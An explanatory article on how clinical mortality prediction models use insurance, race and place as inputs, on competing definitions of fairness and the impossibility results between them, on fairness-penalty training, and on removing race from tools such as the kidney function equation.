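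Age could also explain why Medicaid lowered the predicted risk. One of the five hospitals was a children's hospital, and Medicaid covers many children, who rarely died of COVID-19. The researchers suggest that hospitals could direct more resources to patients with certain characteristics, such as Medicaid coverage. This model's predictions aren't a good reason to favor Medicaid patients, though a hospital might have other good reasons to do so.

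Medicaid ranked higher in a study of sepsis. *A Novel Multi-Task Teacher-Student Architecture with Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Jin, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on 9,476 intensive care patients from the Boston database, with an AUROC of 0.82. Its inputs were doses of drugs that support the heart and blood pressure, four severity-of-illness scores, and demographic fields including race, insurance and marital status. The SOFA score, which measures organ failure, had a SHAP value of 0.147, and a similar score called LODS had 0.033. Being single came next (0.031), then Medicaid (0.023), just ahead of a third severity score, SAPS II (0.020).

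The figures don't show that Medicaid matters more than the illness SAPS II measures, because the severity scores overlap and SOFA may have received credit that SAPS II would have had on its own. They also don't show whether Medicaid raised or lowered the predicted risk. Jin and colleagues conclude that intensive care doctors should consider social factors in their decisions, but a doctor would need to know what Medicaid stands for in these patients before deciding what to do differently.

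### Why White race predicted death in a breast cancer study

In *Mortality prediction with adjuvant tamoxifen in breast cancer*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026) used an international consortium's records of 568 patients taking tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the effect of estrogen on tumors. Of these patients, 110 (19.4%) died. The paper's XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.833 (95% confidence interval 0.725 to 0.941) in 113 test patients.

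White race and age were the two most important inputs in this model and two others the researchers trained. According to SHAP, being White raised the predicted risk of death, as did having a larger tumor, no radiation treatment, and a genetic variant that makes the body poor at converting tamoxifen into its active form.

The researchers write that the result for race could reflect real biological or socioeconomic differences, or a bias in who was included in the data. Their counts strongly suggest that it reflects a bias in who was included.

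| Race as recorded | Patients | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 244 | 97 | 40% |
| Caucasian | 183 | 7 | 4% |
| All other categories | 141 | 6 | 4% |

The tenfold difference between "White" and "Caucasian" is more likely to reflect different wording at different research sites than biology, since the two words normally mean the same thing. More advanced cancer among white women in general wouldn't explain it either, because it would have affected both groups. If the sites did use different words, the "White" column indicates where a patient's record came from.

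The consortium's data in *CYP2D6 Genotype and Adjuvant Tamoxifen* (Province, Goetz and colleagues, 2014) came from 12 projects in nine countries, with no common protocol. The researchers had individual data for every patient but chose not to analyze the patients as a single group because the studies could differ so much.

*CYP2C19\*2 and CYP2C19\*17 variants and effect of tamoxifen on breast cancer recurrence* (Damkier, Kjærsgaard and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for seven of the sites. The average age at diagnosis ranged from 45 to 65, the share of patients whose cancer came back from 1.4% to 35.6%, and the median time until recurrence or the last check from 28 to 124 months. The site with the longest median time also had the most recurrences. If researchers follow one group for ten years and another for two, they will record more deaths in the first group even if both are equally healthy.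 The tamoxifen model had neither the site nor the length of follow-up as an input. The data are public, so someone could test this explanation by counting how often each site used each label.

Differences in who had a genetic test explain much less. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan excluded 4,405 of the consortium's 4,973 patients, mostly because of missing data. But in the largest analysis by Province and colleagues, only 94 of 4,935 patients had no result for the gene. Missing data on age, menopause, tumor size, estrogen receptors and radiation could account for at most about 2,260 more exclusions. That leaves roughly 2,000 patients whose records must have lacked something else, such as whether they died, their race or their other drug treatments. If only some sites recorded these details, the exclusions would have changed both the racial mix and the death rate. The gene can't explain the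 result either, since only 7 of the 110 patients who died had the poorly converting variant.

The model also missed every death among patients labeled Caucasian in the test data. The published rates imply only three such deaths among 33 patients, so this is weak evidence about its accuracy for that group. By the same calculation, it identified 9 of the 16 deaths among patients labeled White. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to treat the two labels as different populations.

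A race column can also contain information from other columns if researchers use them to fill in missing entries. *Death in People with Down syndrome* trained an XGBoost model on Medicaid and Medicare records. Race was missing from about 25% of the Medicaid data, and the researchers filled it in statistically. In such a model, a SHAP value for race partly reflects how the missing entries were filled in.

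### Zip code income and hospital region

*Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026) used a national sample of hospital stays from 2017, which represents 88,875 stays by people aged 60 or over with Alzheimer's disease. Of these stays, 4.7% ended in death. The models' inputs included race, the hospital's region and the income quartile of the patient's home zip code, but not the payer. The XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.887, slightly better than the 0.879 for logistic regression.

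The largest SHAP values were for palliative care, acute respiratory failure, do-not-resuscitate orders, sepsis, kidney injury and age. The researchers describe the administrative and socioeconomic inputs as less important but "non-negligible". A separate regression gives a better idea of how strongly those inputs were associated with death. With the other inputs held constant, patients from the richest quarter of zip codes had 20% lower odds of dying in the hospital than those from the poorest quarter. If a patient from the poorest quarter had a 5% risk, a similar patient from the richest quarter would have a risk of about 4%. Hispanic patients had 17% higher odds than white patients, and there was no clear difference between Black and white patients.

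Palliative care was associated with about six times the odds of death. Alkam and colleagues stress that it is a sign that doctors already recognize how ill a patient is, not a cause of death. Holding this variable constant could hide part of the effect of income, if income affects who gets palliative care.

A model that relies on whether a patient is already receiving palliative care isn't much help in deciding whom to offer it to, so the researchers trained a second version without palliative care or do-not-resuscitate orders. Its AUROC fell to 0.811, and the hospital's region became one of the leading inputs. In their regression, which still included both end-of-life variables, patients in the Mountain states had 43% lower odds of dying in the hospital than patients in New England. This difference was larger than the one between rich and poor zip codes.

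The study counts only hospital deaths, and Alkam and colleagues note that many people with Alzheimer's die elsewhere, including in hospice. Differences in hospice use could therefore explain part of the gap between regions, and between rich and poor zip codes. So the regional gap doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals in the Mountain states give better care.

The ranking alone also doesn't show the direction of an effect. Difficulty swallowing was one of the most important inputs in the XGBoost model, but in the regression it was associated with 43% lower odds of death. The researchers suggest that the tree model may have found interactions that the regression missed, but an input can also rank high simply because it lowers many predictions. Anyone who finds that race or zip code income ranks high needs to check the direction separately.

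Including local conditions in a model makes it easier to work out what location is a proxy for. *Social Determinants of Health and Fentanyl Overdose Mortality Across US Counties* (2026) applied SHAP to a model of county overdose death rates. The disability rate ranked first, followed by high blood pressure, smoking and the percentage of households without a vehicle. High blood pressure is unlikely to cause many fentanyl overdoses, so it is probably a proxy too, perhaps for age or poor health in general. Because the model predicts county death rates, its SHAP values don't apply to individual patients.

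### Low SHAP values and unequal accuracy

A model can be less accurate for disadvantaged people even when socioeconomic inputs have little influence on its predictions. The clearest example is *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024), which used a neural network and more than 8,000 inputs from national registers to predict who among 5.4 million people would die in 2020. The network had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.897 for a model with only age and sex.

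Diagnoses and procedures from specialist care had the highest Shapley values, while socioeconomic inputs had less influence. The 100 most influential inputs that applied to at least 0.1% of people were all medical. Socioeconomic inputs also contributed the least by themselves in a test that scrambled all but one category of input at a time.

But the AUROC was significantly lower for people who were unmarried, were immigrants, had mental health diagnoses or had low pensions. Among people over 65, it was 0.824 for those with the lowest pensions and 0.874 for those with the highest. The AUROC was lower still for people with several of these disadvantages. The simpler model was less accurate overall, but its accuracy didn't differ significantly between these groups.

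These findings are compatible because SHAP values don't depend on whether the predictions are correct, while a group's AUROC depends on how informative all the inputs are for that group.

Suppose a model's only input is whether a person has a serious diagnosis. Of 1,000 people with high pensions and 1,000 with low pensions, 100 in each group die.

| Pension | Diagnosis among those who died | Diagnosis among survivors | AUROC |
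|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.85 |
| Low | 80 of 100 | 225 of 900 | 0.775 |

Pension has an interventional SHAP value of zero because the model doesn't use it. But the model ranks people with low pensions less accurately, because more of the survivors in that group have the diagnosis. Adding pension as an input would improve the predicted risks, since 47% of people with the diagnosis die in the high-pension group and 26% in the low-pension group. But it wouldn't change either AUROC in the table, because everyone in a group has the same pension, so it can't help rank them against each other. Ranking people with low pensions more accurately would require an input that better distinguishes those who die from those who survive.

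The Finnish results are similar. The difference in AUROC came mainly from survivors, because the model wrongly gave high risks to more of those with low pensions. Retraining the network without pension data did not remove the gap, and retraining it without geographic data left similar differences between regions. Matching people by age and sex removed the gap for immigrants but not for the other three groups.

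Vabalas and colleagues also checked whether the model had less information about people with low pensions. These people had fewer socioeconomic records but about as many medical records, which contributed more to the predictions. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but they suggest that people with low pensions may differ more from one another, so those who are about to die stand out less.

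A gap in performance can also favor a minority group. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, one version of the intensive care model, which never received race as an input, had an AUROC of 0.911 for Black patients and 0.864 for white patients. So few of the Black patients died that the difference could be due to chance.

### From a SHAP value to a reason

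These studies show that models use payer, race and place to predict death, but SHAP seldom shows why those variables are predictive. Comparing SHAP values between groups can partly explain this. Kambara, Chukka and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Explainable machine learning for health disparities*, though for type 2 diabetes rather than death. They trained a random forest on data from 44,056 volunteers in a US research program and averaged each input's SHAP values separately for Black, Hispanic and white participants.

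The average predicted risk of diabetes was 41.5% for Black participants and 29.9% for white participants, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. Income raised the average prediction by 2.6 points for Black participants and lowered it by 1.2 for white participants, so it accounted for 3.8 points of the gap. Waist size accounted for 3.1 points and education for 2.2. This breakdown is more informative than a single value for race because it identifies conditions that someone could measure and perhaps change. But Kambara and colleagues caution that SHAP values may reflect correlations rather than causes.

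The method can also divide a gap only among the model's inputs. In the tamoxifen study, it would probably assign much of the difference between White and Caucasian patients to the race columns. If the real reason is that some sites followed their patients for longer, the method could not show this unless the model included the site or the length of follow-up.

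## What fairness means when the predicted outcome is death

Knowing why a model scores one group higher than another doesn't settle whether the difference is fair. Few people would call a model unfair for predicting more deaths among 85-year-olds than among 30-year-olds, but many would object if it missed a larger share of dying Black patients than of other dying patients. Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of fairness that each sound reasonable, but a model usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

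### Four definitions

Let S be a patient's score and A the patient's group. Y is 1 if the patient dies, and F is 1 if the hospital flags the patient. Three of the definitions compare groups:

- equal selection rates: P(F = 1 | A) is the same in every group
- equal error rates: P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) and P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) are each the same in every group
- calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = s in every group, for every score s

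**Equal selection rates**, also called statistical or demographic parity, require a hospital that flags 10% of its white patients to flag 10% of its Black patients, even if one group is older or sicker. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this criterion suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify when predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The same objection applies to predicting death. However, checking selection rates doesn't require outcome data, so deaths missing from the record can't distort the result.

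Under **equal error rates**, also called equalized odds, the model misses the same share of dying patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of survivors. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal false negative rates.

**Calibration within groups** means that scores match the observed risk in each group, not just overall. *Designing equitable algorithms* treats this as a principle of fairness in its own right, because decisions based on calibrated scores treat patients with the same risk the same way. But a model that is calibrated within groups can still predict poorly, like the earlier model that gave everyone in a zip code the same risk.

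**Counterfactual fairness** applies to individuals. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a prediction is fair to a patient if it would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group:

P(S_{A←a} = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S_{A←a′} = s | X = x, A = a)

Here X is the rest of the patient's record, and A←a′ means changing the patient's group from a to a′ along with everything the group affects. Editing only the race field is therefore not enough, because if a Black patient had been white, he might also have had different insurance, earlier treatment and healthier kidneys.

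Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only inputs that the protected attribute doesn't affect. A mortality model built this way could use age, but it would generally have to omit insurance, zip code and many test results. Omitting them could hurt the people the definition is meant to protect. If years of poor care have made Black patients sicker, their risk really is higher, and a doctor deciding whom to see first needs a score that includes the extra risk. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some of these inputs.

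*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the counterfactual definition of fairness depends on which imagined worlds researchers choose to compare. For race, they would have to decide whether a patient imagined as another race also grew up in another neighborhood and went to another school, and they can't determine that from hospital data.

### Why calibrated scores lead to unequal error rates

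Suppose a model gives every patient a score of either 50% or 10%, and the scores are calibrated in two groups of 1,000 patients. The hospital flags everyone who scores at least 30%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 50% score | 200 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 100 | 50 |
| Patients with a 10% score | 800 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 80 | 90 |
| All deaths | 180 | 140 |
| False negative rate | 80 / 180 = 44% | 90 / 140 = 64% |
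| False positive rate | 100 / 820 = 12% | 50 / 860 = 6% |

A given score corresponds to the same risk of death in both groups, and the threshold is the same. But most of the deaths in group 2 are among patients with low scores, so the model misses a larger share of deaths in group 2 than in group 1.

The hospital could lower group 2's false negative rate to 44% by also flagging about 278 low-scoring patients in that group. That would find 28 more of the patients who die, but it would raise the group's false positive rate from 6% to 35%. Alternatively, the hospital could stop flagging 71 high-scoring patients in group 1. Both groups would then have a false negative rate of 64%, but the hospital would miss 36 more deaths in group 1 without helping anyone in group 2. Equalizing selection rates at 10% would be even worse for group 1, because the hospital would no longer flag 100 people who each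 have a 50% risk of death.

### The impossibility result

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with a high-risk label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ this much, a tool that meets the company's criterion must have unequal error rates.

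Her proof uses an equation that holds for any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For a mortality model, p is the group's death rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged patients who die. In the table, PPV is 50% in both groups, so the middle fraction is 1. For group 1, the equation gives an FPR of 0.18 / 0.82 × 100 / 180, or 12%. If two groups have the same PPV but different death rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR, except in extreme cases such as a model that never flags a survivor.

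Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Patients who die have the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who survive have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal death rates or the model predicts every death perfectly. To see why, let a be the average score of patients who die and b the average score of survivors. If a model is calibrated, a group's average score equals its death rate:

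pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to b = p(1 − a + b)

If a and b are the same in both groups but p differs, the second equation holds for both groups only if the bracket is zero. Then b is 0 and a is 1, so every survivor scores 0% and everyone who dies scores 100%. In the table, the average score of patients who die is 32% in group 1 and 24% in group 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires either nearly equal death rates across groups or nearly perfect predictions. The result also applies to doctors' estimates and to models that don't use race. Equal death rates make it possible to meet all three, but they don't guarantee that a particular model will.

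Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness has to remain. For a model that is calibrated over all patients together, they show that:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of deaths − group's share of survivors)

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in average score, measured separately among patients who die and among survivors. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups in death rate among patients with the same score. In the table, group 1 has 56% of the deaths and 49% of the survivors, and the mean squared error is 0.114. The total is therefore about 0.0085, all of it imbalance because the scores are calibrated in both groups.

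An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while a more accurate model reduces total unfairness. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness methods mostly made such exchanges, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. A small total can still be misleading, because gaps in opposite directions cancel each other out.

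### A palliative care model that missed more Black patients

In 2023, Teeple and colleagues audited a palliative care model using 58,464 hospital stays, excluding obstetric, rehabilitation and hospice patients. The table compares Black patients with non-Hispanic white patients when the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of death of at least 30%.

| | White | Black | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
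|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.814 | 0.865 | 0.051 (0.044 to 0.059) |
| False positive rate | 0.159 | 0.099 | −0.060 (−0.067 to −0.052) |
| False negative rate | 0.384 | 0.433 | 0.049 (0.023 to 0.078) |

The model missed about 43 of every 100 Black patients who died within six months, compared with 38 of every 100 white patients who did. This gap didn't show up in AUROC, calibration or a measure of overall prediction error.

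The false negative rate was 60% for Hispanic patients. It was 57% for patients with Medicaid and 59% for those with no recorded insurance, compared with 41% for Medicare patients. When patients were grouped by the average income of their zip code, the rate was 50% in the poorest quarter and 31% in the richest. But the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Asian patients (28%) than among white patients.

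The difference in death rates explains little of the gap between Black and white patients. The published figures imply that about 12% of white patients and 11% of Black patients died. With rates that close, the impossibility result requires only a small imbalance. The same figures imply that the model flagged about 21% of white patients and 15% of Black patients.

Age is a more likely explanation, though Teeple and colleagues describe it only as a possible mechanism. Black patients were younger by about a third of a standard deviation, and the model missed 71% of deaths in the youngest quarter of patients (under about 48), compared with 38% in the oldest quarter (over about 71). As a hypothetical example, suppose those two rates apply to young and old patients of any race. If 10% of the white patients who die are young and the rest are old, the model misses 41% of white deaths. If 25% of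 the Black patients who die are young, it misses 46% of Black deaths. The gap of 5 percentage points is about the size of the real one, even though the model misses deaths at the same rate for Black and white patients of the same age.

The gap can still harm patients even if age accounts for all of it, because a dying 45-year-old needs a conversation about treatment as much as a dying 80-year-old does. Black Americans are more likely to die young, so a comparison that holds age constant leaves out part of the disparity.

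Whether to expect equal error rates depends on how the groups differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) compares several possibilities. In one, patients with the same age and illnesses have the same risk in both groups, but one group is younger. The best possible model is then calibrated in both groups but generally has different error rates. In another, dying patients have similar records in both groups, and so do survivors, but a larger share of one group dies. A model that doesn't use group membership then has equal error rates but isn't calibrated within groups. The paper concludes that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data reflect real disparities, and recommends that anyone comparing groups also state what they assume about the causes of the differences.

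### Who is harmed depends on how the hospital uses the score

Suppose the hospital in the invented two-group example offers a palliative care consultation to every flagged patient. The errors then do more harm in group 2, where 64% of dying patients get no offer, compared with 44% in group 1.

Now suppose the hospital has too few intensive care beds and gives flagged patients the lowest priority. The model's errors then harm patients who are flagged but would survive with treatment. These patients make up 12% of the survivors in group 1 and 6% in group 2, so the same scores now do more harm in group 1. Similarly, the lower false positive rate for Black patients in the palliative care audit would favor them if a high score counted against a patient, though that model was not designed for allocating beds. Chouldechova makes the same distinction for courts, where a high score can lead either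 to a stricter penalty or to help in avoiding another offense.

Calibration doesn't determine who should get a bed, either. If patients in group 1 die more often because they have had worse care, a calibrated score will correctly give them a higher risk, and the hospital will turn them away because of that score.

One way to take the consequences into account is to calculate a model's **net benefit** for each group. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, use this formula:

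net benefit = share flagged who die − share flagged who survive × t / (1 − t)

Both shares are fractions of the whole group, and t is the risk at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. If a consultation is worthwhile at a risk of 30% or more, t / (1 − t) is 3/7, so an unnecessary consultation does 3/7 as much harm as a needed one does good. The net benefit per 1,000 patients is 100 − 100 × 3/7 in group 1, equivalent to about 57 needed consultations, compared with about 29 in group 2.

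Flagging another 278 low-scoring patients would equalize the false negative rates, but it would reduce the net benefit in group 2 to −51. By this measure, group 2 would be better off without the model. If consultations are worthwhile even at a 10% risk, however, the 30% threshold is too high, and the hospital should flag everyone in both groups, which would leave no false negatives in either.

The 2022 study argues that one threshold is best for every group if the model is calibrated within each group and the benefits and harms are the same across groups. This assumes that the data record outcomes equally well in each group and that the hospital can act on every flag, which a cancer clinic can't do if it reviews only six patients a week.

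Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Fair Predictions* that when resources are limited, how a model ranks patients matters more than the exact probabilities it assigns. Comparing each group's AUROC, as the Finnish study of one-year mortality did, shows only how well a model ranks people within a group. Wang and colleagues instead pair patients from different groups and measure how often the patient who dies sooner has the higher score. They report that this revealed biases in heart disease models that existing measures missed.

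A simpler version of this measure compares a patient who dies with one who survives. In the invented example, the patient who dies has the higher risk score in 75% of pairs when that patient is from group 1 and the survivor is from group 2, but in only 62% when the groups are reversed, counting ties as half. A short list would tend to disadvantage group 2. But these scores are calibrated, so if they were fine enough to avoid ties, closing the gap would require ranking some patients above others at higher risk.

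*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and trying to improve it most for the group that benefits least. If capacity is limited, prioritizing that group can reduce the total benefit, so the paper suggests plotting the possible compromises.

Sometimes a hospital can allocate places more fairly without reaching fewer of the patients who die. Suppose it has 200 places for the 300 patients with a 50% score. Choosing at random would give about 133 places to group 1 and 67 to group 2, with false negative rates of 63% and 76%. Giving 112 places to group 1 and 88 to group 2 would make both rates 69%. Either way, the hospital would expect to reach 100 patients who die. Real scores are rarely tied like this, so moving places between groups usually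 reaches fewer of the patients who die.

### Training a model to meet a fairness criterion

Developers can also try to build fairness into a model by changing what it minimizes during training:

prediction error + λ × violation of the fairness criterion

When λ is zero, the model is trained without a fairness penalty, and a larger λ gives fairness more weight. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested this method on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The data came from 198,644 patients at Stanford, 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston and about 8 million hospital admissions in insurance claims. The outcomes included death in the hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days, and the attributes were age, sex and race or ethnicity. They tried six penalties, each at ten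 values of λ. The penalties covered equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal opportunity, each measured in two ways.

The penalties usually reduced the violation they targeted. But with few exceptions, the stronger the penalty on unequal error rates, the worse the model performed in every group, including the groups the penalty was supposed to help. Calibration errors, which tended to be small in every group without the penalties, generally grew too.

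The effects of penalizing unequal selection rates varied more. In the Stanford readmission model, one such penalty raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. But improving one kind of fairness could worsen another. In the Stanford mortality model, penalizing score differences between groups among patients who died increased the score differences between the groups as a whole, whether they were defined by age, sex or race. In the readmission model, a strong penalty meant to equalize the scores of readmitted men and women instead widened the gap between those scores.

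Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah note that other training methods might have smaller drawbacks. They conclude that meeting a fairness criterion is not enough to make care more equal and may make it less equal. They think hospitals should judge a model by what happens to patients after it triggers an intervention, and should sometimes decide not to use a model.

Later work tried to improve predictions for the worst-off group instead of making all groups equal. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with several alternatives, such as training a separate model for each group, using equal amounts of data from each group, and giving more weight to groups with poor results. The comparison covered five prediction tasks, three of which were predicting death in the hospital. With few exceptions, no alternative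 was better than ordinary training on everyone's data.

The Stanford mortality model was less well calibrated for Black patients, with an average calibration error of 0.0065 compared with 0.0027 for all patients. Training on equal amounts of data from each group reduced the error for Black patients by 0.0035. The data included only 8,189 Black patients, about 160 of whom died. The researchers suggest that further improvement may require more data or more informative data, which fits Elzayn and Goldin's result that greater accuracy reduces total unfairness.

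Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested penalties for unequal error rates in models that predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease to guide statin treatment, using data from 5.8 million people. Strong penalties brought the error rates of racial and ethnic groups closer together but reduced the net benefit for every group. Most of the loss came from miscalibration, which would lead doctors to treat people at the wrong level of risk. Adjusting the treatment thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

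A lighter adjustment had better results in intensive care. Noman and colleagues trained their mortality model normally, then retrained only its final layers on a sample with equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The typical false positive rate fell from 31% to 23% for Medicare patients and from 23% to 18% for Medicaid patients, narrowing the gap from 8 percentage points to 5. The model still identified at least about 80% of the deaths in each insurance group.

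A model with a smaller gap between groups isn't always better. The study of case-based prompting compared four ways of prompting a language model to predict death in intensive care, and the table shows the false negative rates.

| Method | White patients | Other patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 25.1% | 33.6% | 8.4 |
| "Fair" | 30.9% | 33.2% | 2.3 |
| "System 2" | 22.1% | 25.7% | 3.6 |
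| Case-based | 25.3% | 27.5% | 2.2 |

The method labeled "Fair" narrowed the racial gap almost entirely by missing more deaths among white patients. Case-based prompting had the smallest gap, but "System 2" missed fewer deaths in both groups. A method can also miss fewer deaths by flagging more people, so a hospital would need to compare false positive rates as well. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* found that differences between age groups were harder to reduce, with a gap in false negative rates of 12.6 percentage points even under the best method.

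## Whether to remove, keep or replace these variables

Fairness penalties and retraining change how a model learns from its inputs. A hospital can also choose the inputs, by removing a variable such as race, keeping it, or replacing it with a measure of what it stands for. People who disagree about these options still share some premises. The NYC Health Department, in its *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025), accepts that race is one of the strongest predictors of health outcomes, because it is correlated with the effects of racism, but still campaigns to remove race from clinical formulas. Most of the literature concerns race alone, and parts of each argument don't apply to zip codes or insurance.

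### The case for removing race

The department founded a coalition in 2021, and ten health systems joined it. The coalition holds that race is a social and political category, not a biological trait like age or height. A form that offers only "Black" and "non-Black" has no correct answer for many people of mixed race, and one in seven US babies is now of mixed race.

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that a predictor can be useful whether it is social, biological or both. For example, doctors use a family history of breast cancer to estimate a woman's risk, even though relatives share both genes and living conditions and nobody knows exactly how much each contributes.

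The coalition's second premise is that race terms lead doctors to treat a disparity as biological. The clearest example is lung function tests, which compare each patient's breath with a predicted normal value. For decades, that value was based on the assumption that Black people's lungs hold 10% to 15% less air than white people's. If polluted air had damaged a Black patient's lungs, the result could still be reported as normal. According to the NYC Health Department, one study found that race-neutral equations increased the number of Black patients with identifiable restrictive lung problems by 40%.

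This premise is weaker for a model that predicts death. A lung equation defines what is normal, while a mortality model only estimates how many patients will die and doesn't imply that the deaths are natural or acceptable. But a doctor who sees race in a SHAP plot could still conclude that they are.

The third premise is that race terms steer care away from patients who need it. A 2007 calculator that estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after an earlier cesarean gave Black and Latino women lower chances than white women. Roughly 20% of the certified nurse midwives in one survey reported its use to talk women out of trying or to keep them from doing so. In 2021, its developers replaced race and ethnicity with a history of high blood pressure.

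But removing a race term can both help and harm the same patient. Without the race adjustment, a Black patient's lung function results look worse, which may lead to an earlier diagnosis but can also count against the patient when doctors use the test to decide who is fit for surgery. The third premise therefore needs checking for each use of a tool.

### The kidney function equation

The best evidence on removal comes from kidney disease, because hospitals have taken race out of the equation used to measure kidney function and researchers have measured some of the results. The equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which shows how well the kidneys filter blood. Before 2021, the two most common versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

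The race adjustment to eGFR delayed transplants for Black patients. Patients who aren't yet on dialysis need an eGFR below 20 to build up priority on the waiting list. Suppose the adjustment adds 16% and a patient's unadjusted eGFR is falling by 2 points a year. A patient who isn't Black qualifies when it reaches 20, but a Black patient has to wait until it reaches about 17, almost a year and a half later.

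Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold for transplant eligibility sooner when their kidney function was estimated without the race adjustment. A national study from the same year, cited by the NYC Health Department, estimated that removing the adjustment could make 31,000 more Black Americans eligible for transplant evaluation and 300,000 more eligible for referral to a kidney specialist.

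In 2021, a task force of two national kidney organizations recommended an equation without race. The United Network for Organ Sharing, which then ran the national waiting list, prohibited race-based estimates in July 2022, and in January 2023 it told transplant programs to give Black patients back the waiting time they had lost (The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025)).

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied this second change in 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, programs had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 candidates, crediting them with a median of 1.7 more years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly in parallel with the trend among other candidates.

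The study estimated that other candidates gained 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings, but this was not statistically significant, and a small loss could be hard to detect. Donated kidneys are scarce, and if every extra one had come from these candidates, they would have lost roughly 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings.

These results support compensating patients for a past error. They are weaker evidence about the effect of removing race from a prediction, because the policy also backdated patients' waiting time, which moved them up a list. A hospital that only drops race from a mortality model makes no comparable correction for the patients it has already scored.

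The correction also missed many people. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received one in the year after the mandate. At the center in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients were eligible and 109 received a correction. Another 104 had no record of the required blood test. Patients who saw no doctor until their kidneys failed would have had no early test, so the correction probably missed some of those with the worst access to care.

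Removing race also reduced accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies that compared estimates with measured kidney function. One found that a refitted equation without race put patients in the right disease stage about as often but still had a modest bias. The other found a larger bias and poorer accuracy. Both supported using a different blood test, cystatin C, which gives estimates whose accuracy doesn't depend on race. Race is unusually easy to replace in the kidney equation because a laboratory can measure a substitute, but no single blood test could replace it in a model that predicts death.

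Efforts to remove race from clinical tools have spread beyond kidney care, but unevenly. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four tools. After they changed the kidney equation, 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list, and 63 of them received kidneys in 2023 (AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*). KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

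The Markup cites a March 2025 count of 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity. The California Health Care Foundation describes many lesser-known tools in medical records and vendors' software, with no consistent inventory of them. Even the race-free kidney equation isn't used for every decision. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organizations were still urging its use for decisions about medication.

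### Race in Medicare's dialysis ratings

Medicare rates dialysis centers partly by comparing their patients' deaths with the number a formula predicts. The formula includes race and ethnicity, but in July 2025 Medicare stopped collecting that information on the form for new kidney failure patients. It hasn't made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

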